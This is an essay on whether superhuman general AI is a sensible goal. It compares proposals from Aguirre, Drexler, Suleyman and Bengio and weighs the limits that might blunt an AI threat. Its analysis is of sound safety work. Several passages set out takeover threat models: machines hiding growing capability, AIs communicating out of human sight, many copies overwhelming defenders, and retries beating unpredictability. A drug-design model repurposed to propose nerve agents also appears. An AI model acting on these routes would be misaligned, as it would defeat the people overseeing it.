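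A machine could still improve on people by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better choices raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although each would still take years.

### Ranking the domains

This table ranks the domains by how far the limit lies above the best human performance, from most to least. The distances are measured in different units, such as pawns, days and percentage points, so the order is partly a judgement.

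| Domain | Evidence of room above the best humans | Where the ceiling is |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Forecasts without computers were useful for a day or two; computer forecasts are now useful for about ten days | Two weeks by the classical estimate, possibly a month |
| Go | Programs can give top players at least two stones | Unknown, but above current programs |
| Chess | Programs can give top players about 2.4 pawns | Probably not far above current programs |
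| Persuasion by text | AI moves opinions about four points further than coached debaters | Unknown |
| Forecasting events | AI is about level with the best individuals | Unknown; guesses range from slightly to well above them |
| Time needed for a clinical trial | Better planning can save some time | The speed of the disease and of the drug's effects |
| Draughts | The best player almost never lost | Perfect play, which computers have reached |

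Forecasting's place in the table is the least certain. It belongs near chess if superforecasters are as far below the limit as chess champions are, but near the bottom if AI systems remain level with superforecasters for several years despite more computing power and better information.

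## Whether a general superhuman system is a desirable target

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that a machine that outperformed people at practically everything would be a bad thing to build. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. He thinks developers will probably manage to build such a machine with known techniques, and he wants governments to stop them.

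Aguirre's main concern is control. The head of a large company can't follow everything that happens in it but can usually understand the overall picture. In Aguirre's thought experiment, everyone else in the company works a hundred times as fast, so they do almost five months of work in a day. A superintelligence would also do things too complex for any executive to understand, and Aguirre compares the person in charge of it to a fern in charge of General Motors.

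The comparison leaves out that people, unlike ferns, design the machine, test it and decide what to connect it to. This advantage helps only if the tests show how the machine will behave later. Most proposals for safer AI are ways to make the machine's behaviour easier to predict or limit.

### Choosing a more specific goal

In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that researchers should stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They wanted one vague goal to have less influence over which projects get money and what counts as progress, but they did not propose restricting any kind of system.

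Blili-Hamelin and colleagues listed six "traps" created by the goal of building artificial general intelligence. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for because it will supposedly do everything. They recommended setting more specific and more varied goals, and giving more people a say in choosing them.

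A specific goal makes harm easier to notice, though the goal itself can still be terrible. A team that wants to detect blood poisoning earlier can count the cases its system misses and the false alarms it raises, whereas a team that wants to build AGI has no comparable failures to count. But this is an argument against vague goals more than against general systems, since a laboratory could specify in detail what a general system should do.

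Goldfeder and colleagues also reject AGI as a goal and propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead, mainly because they expect specialists to work better. Unlike an argument based on safety, theirs would be much weaker if generalists turned out to work just as well.

### Building narrower systems

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to limit what a system covers and how much it does on its own. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposes systems that far surpass people in particular domains, such as medicine or clean energy. He says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could control a machine designed to keep getting smarter than them. Because such a machine would keep changing, every laboratory and government would have to keep controlling it forever. He expects control problems to be "less severe" with a set of domain-specific systems.

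Suleyman's example is Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from a medical journal, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or textbooks, so the real gap is probably smaller. MAI-DxO is also less narrow than it looks, because it instructs general language models to act as a panel of doctors. Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be creative, which is a broad task.

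Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, had suggested a more thorough division of labour six years earlier. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "Comprehensive AI Services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a task such as translating a document. Some of the services build new ones when someone needs a task done that no existing service can do. Together, the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. In a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he said that the word "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

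Drexler's proposal therefore restricts the parts rather than the whole. Suppose a city needs a new power station. One system proposes several designs, another predicts their costs and effects, others look for flaws, and people choose. He expects this to reduce harm in three ways:

- Each system has a task with a definite end and a limited budget, so acquiring power or resources would not help it.
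- Systems with different training check one another, and they find it hard to cooperate against people if they keep no memory of earlier exchanges.
- AI improves through a research process that people can watch, instead of inside a machine that rewrites itself.

Drexler accepts that the same services could help people build dangerous agents or addictive products, and that researchers need to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent. In 2023 he conceded that language models had seriously weakened his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build. He still knew of no persuasive argument that such an agent would be safer or more valuable, but he thought people would probably build one anyway.

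### Knowledge without goals

A system can have general knowledge without acting in the world. Also in 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which may be as general and knowledgeable as its developers can make it but has no goals of its own. One part produces theories that could explain the available data. Another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities, such as the chance that a drug will damage the liver. Because the system considers several theories at once, it should be less likely to give a confident wrong answer.

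Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to reduce harm because a system without goals has no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. They also want to use it to supervise other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the probability were too high.

The threshold would have to be very low. If it were one in a million and the agent took a million actions a day, each with a risk just below the threshold, people could expect about one serious accident every day.

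People can also easily turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. A user or a short program could repeatedly ask it which step would best achieve a goal, carry out that step and report the result. A Scientist AI would therefore protect people only if its owners controlled who could use it and how. Nobody has shown that developers can train a superhuman predictor without accidentally giving it goals.

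### Restricting a combination of properties

Aguirre's proposal targets systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He thinks people can usually manage a system that lacks one of these. For example, a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives, and AlphaFold is extremely capable but only works on molecules. A weak personal assistant can be both general and autonomous without much danger. A system with all three properties can replace people in almost any role and may escape their control.

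He wants governments to adopt four kinds of rules:

- Companies must measure and report the computing power they use to train and run large models.
- No model may use more than 10^27 operations in total, or more than 10^20 per second when it runs.
- Developers of systems with all three properties must pay for any harm the systems cause, even if nobody was careless. Executives may be personally liable.
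- Developers need a licence for powerful systems, and for the most powerful ones they have to prove safety before they start building.

Governments could enforce the limits on computing because only a few companies make the necessary chips. They could require these companies to build in controls, such as a licence that expires unless someone renews it.

The limits are less strict than they appear. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to process text at human speed. A system running at the maximum could therefore contain 10,000 to 100,000 copies of such a model, each as fast as a person. The limit on training would also weaken as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after four years developers could do with 10^27 operations what had initially taken 81 times as many. Aguirre expects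 this, and says governments may have to lower the limits or replace them with rules based on what a system can do.

Making developers liable is a more precise measure, but a company can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that destroys it. Aguirre agrees that liability can't prevent large-scale harm by itself, so he also wants licences. He admits that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because making a system much better in one tends to improve it in the others.

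### What generality is good for

Broad knowledge can make a system safer. Aguirre points out that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough, even though driving seems like a narrow task. For example, it should slow down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow. Drexler makes a similar point about translation, where knowledge of the world improves the result without giving the program any goal of changing the world. He also wants systems to predict what people would approve of, which takes broad knowledge of people. These examples support building systems with general knowledge, but they don't support giving those systems general freedom to act.

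Testing may also be simpler with one general system. A thousand specialists need a thousand sets of tests, and if they work together, almost half a million pairs could interact badly. But a general system can also fail in each of its uses. A chess program may make a surprising move, but it can only play chess, whereas nobody can list everything a general system might do. If thousands of organisations use the same general model, they all share its flaws.

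The best argument for generality is that many problems span several fields. To stop a pandemic, a government needs to know about viruses, factories, transport, law and public opinion. It could ask a specialist system about each, but *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that people will struggle to interpret the combined results and will want a more capable agent to do it for them. Aguirre himself imagines an AGI that reads every new medical paper, plans treatments and coordinates the staff of a whole hospital. He adds that the same abilities would let a crime syndicate hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of people at once.

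He thinks specialised systems and other controllable tools could deliver most of the benefits of AI, and accepts that some cures would come later. He calls this "a real cost" but argues that almost everyone would still benefit in the end.

One can estimate how much risk would justify waiting to build a general system. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a general system would prevent half of these deaths and specialised systems would prevent none. Waiting ten years would then lead to 300 million deaths that the general system would have prevented, equal to just under 4% of the people alive today. On these assumptions, waiting saves lives overall if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than four percentage points. If specialised systems could prevent most of the same deaths, a much smaller reduction would be enough. Disagreements about whether to wait are often about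 these numbers rather than about what matters.

### Commercial pressure

Companies have strong reasons to build general agents even if specialists would be safer. The owner of a general system can sell to every industry instead of having to choose one. One of Drexler's readers added that an agent that earns money in any way it can find is enormously valuable to its owner, whereas someone has to think of a use for a set of services.

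Supervision also takes time. An AI that needs one second per step finishes a 100-step task in under two minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds checking each step, the task takes 52 minutes. Companies will accept this delay while the AI makes many mistakes. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 54% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 98% of the time, and the checks start to look like a waste of money. But a high success rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that a system will avoid rare actions that would do enormous damage.

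Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to cooperate to prevent this. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft was willing to give up some capability to keep humans in control. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) interpreted his plan as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in that race. A company in this position may find it hard to keep its restrictions if customers prefer a competitor's unrestricted model.

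Some commercial pressure favours specialised systems. Aguirre notes that large models cost a lot to run, so developers often use them to train smaller, specialised ones. This makes specialised systems more common, but it doesn't prevent general ones, because developers have to build the large model first.

### Specialists that add up to a generalist

Drexler, Aguirre, and Goldfeder and colleagues all want to combine specialists into larger systems. If the combination can do everything a general agent can, it may be just as dangerous. Its safety advantage is that its parts have to exchange information, and people can read the messages, limit the connections and decide what the system should aim for. Aguirre warns that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in ways people can't understand, so developers would again have to choose between safety and speed.

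A reader of the "organic lunches" essay suggested that a large number of AIs might protect people. The reader argued that AIs that cooperate would learn from one another and get ahead of any that didn't, and that together they could stop one that behaved badly. The essay's author replied that this works only if the flaws in their goals cancel out. A thousand AIs with different flaws may correct one another's mistakes, but if developers trained them all in a similar way, they may share the same flaw, leaving nobody to correct it.

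### Dangerous specialists

A specialised system can be dangerous if its task is harmful. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with an AI that they used to design drugs. It normally avoided toxic molecules, but for the experiment they rewarded it for finding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted would be even deadlier. The researchers did not make any of these molecules, which would have taken ingredients and skill that the program couldn't supply.

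Aguirre therefore wants stricter rules for an expert system in virology even if it is narrow and only answers questions. Such a system can do harm without goals or knowledge of strategy, because its user can supply both.

Dangerous systems also tend to get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. By then, a small criminal group might be able to afford a capability that today only a few companies can afford and choose to restrict.

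### Whether limits make AI safe

Kelly and Hoel argued from the limits of intelligence that a superintelligence is very unlikely or impossible. The "organic lunches" essay replies that a machine would only have to overcome human defences at the tasks that matter, which need not be many and might include hacking, persuasion and planning.

A trade-off between abilities would prevent a machine from being best at everything, but it might also make a dangerous machine easier to build, because developers could give up harmless abilities for harmful ones. Suppose a developer's budget allows scores that add up to 150 across hacking, medicine and music, and human defenders score 70 at hacking. A generalist with 50 in each subject could not get past them, but a machine with 100 in hacking and 25 in each of the others could.

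Trade-offs between abilities would offer some protection if a catastrophe required many superhuman skills at once. A machine that had to take power by itself might need to break into computers, win allies, run factories and foresee how governments would respond. But several specialised machines could share the work, or people could do the parts that the machine did badly.

A machine can also gain power without becoming more intelligent, by running faster or in many copies. Ten thousand copies of a system with the skill of an ordinary hacker could examine far more software than a small security team could defend.

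Kelly points out that progress takes experiments as well as thought, but that may do little to protect us. The essay predicts that people will give a useful AI access to data, tools and the outside world, and warns that they might not have time to react even if its abilities grew slowly. A machine whose goals conflicted with ours would have a reason to hide how capable it had become.

### Which limits would weaken the threat

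A limit protects people only if it affects something that a dangerous machine, or a person who uses one, would need:

| Limit | Would it weaken the threat? |
|---|---|
| The speed of light and other distant physical limits | No, because they lie too far above human ability |
| Being unable to solve every computable problem | No, because hardly any of those problems matter to an attacker |
| Ceilings near the human level in hacking, persuasion and planning | Partly, because a machine could still be faster and more numerous |
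| A trade-off between being broad and being good at each task | Only if an attack needs many skills from one system |
| Events that nobody can predict | Partly, because long plans would fail more often |
| Slow experiments and factories | Yes for new weapons and robots, but hardly at all for attacks on software |
| A need for huge amounts of computing power | Yes, as long as governments can find and switch off the data centres |

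Unpredictability protects less against an attacker who can try again. A plan with ten steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds only about 11% of the time. But if failed attempts go unnoticed and don't harm the attacker, 20 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Good monitoring therefore makes unpredictability a much stronger protection.

Slow progress would also give people time to respond. If a mind has to consist of many specialised parts, as one reader of the "organic lunches" essay suggested, AI should improve gradually and in many places, and no single system would suddenly get far ahead. But people could also lose control gradually. Aguirre worries that executives and generals will follow an AI's advice because it keeps being right, until all they do is approve its decisions. This could happen however slow progress is, because the machines only have to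 be better than the people they advise.

A trade-off between intelligence and consistency of goals might matter more than any trade-off between skills. The essay suggests that people rarely pursue one goal consistently, and that a machine that did would be more effective and harder to stop. A reader asked whether flexible intelligence might require changeable goals. If it did, a highly intelligent machine would be less likely to spend years pursuing something people didn't want. The author thought that human intelligence and changeable goals might have evolved together, but saw no reason why every intelligent system would have to develop that way.
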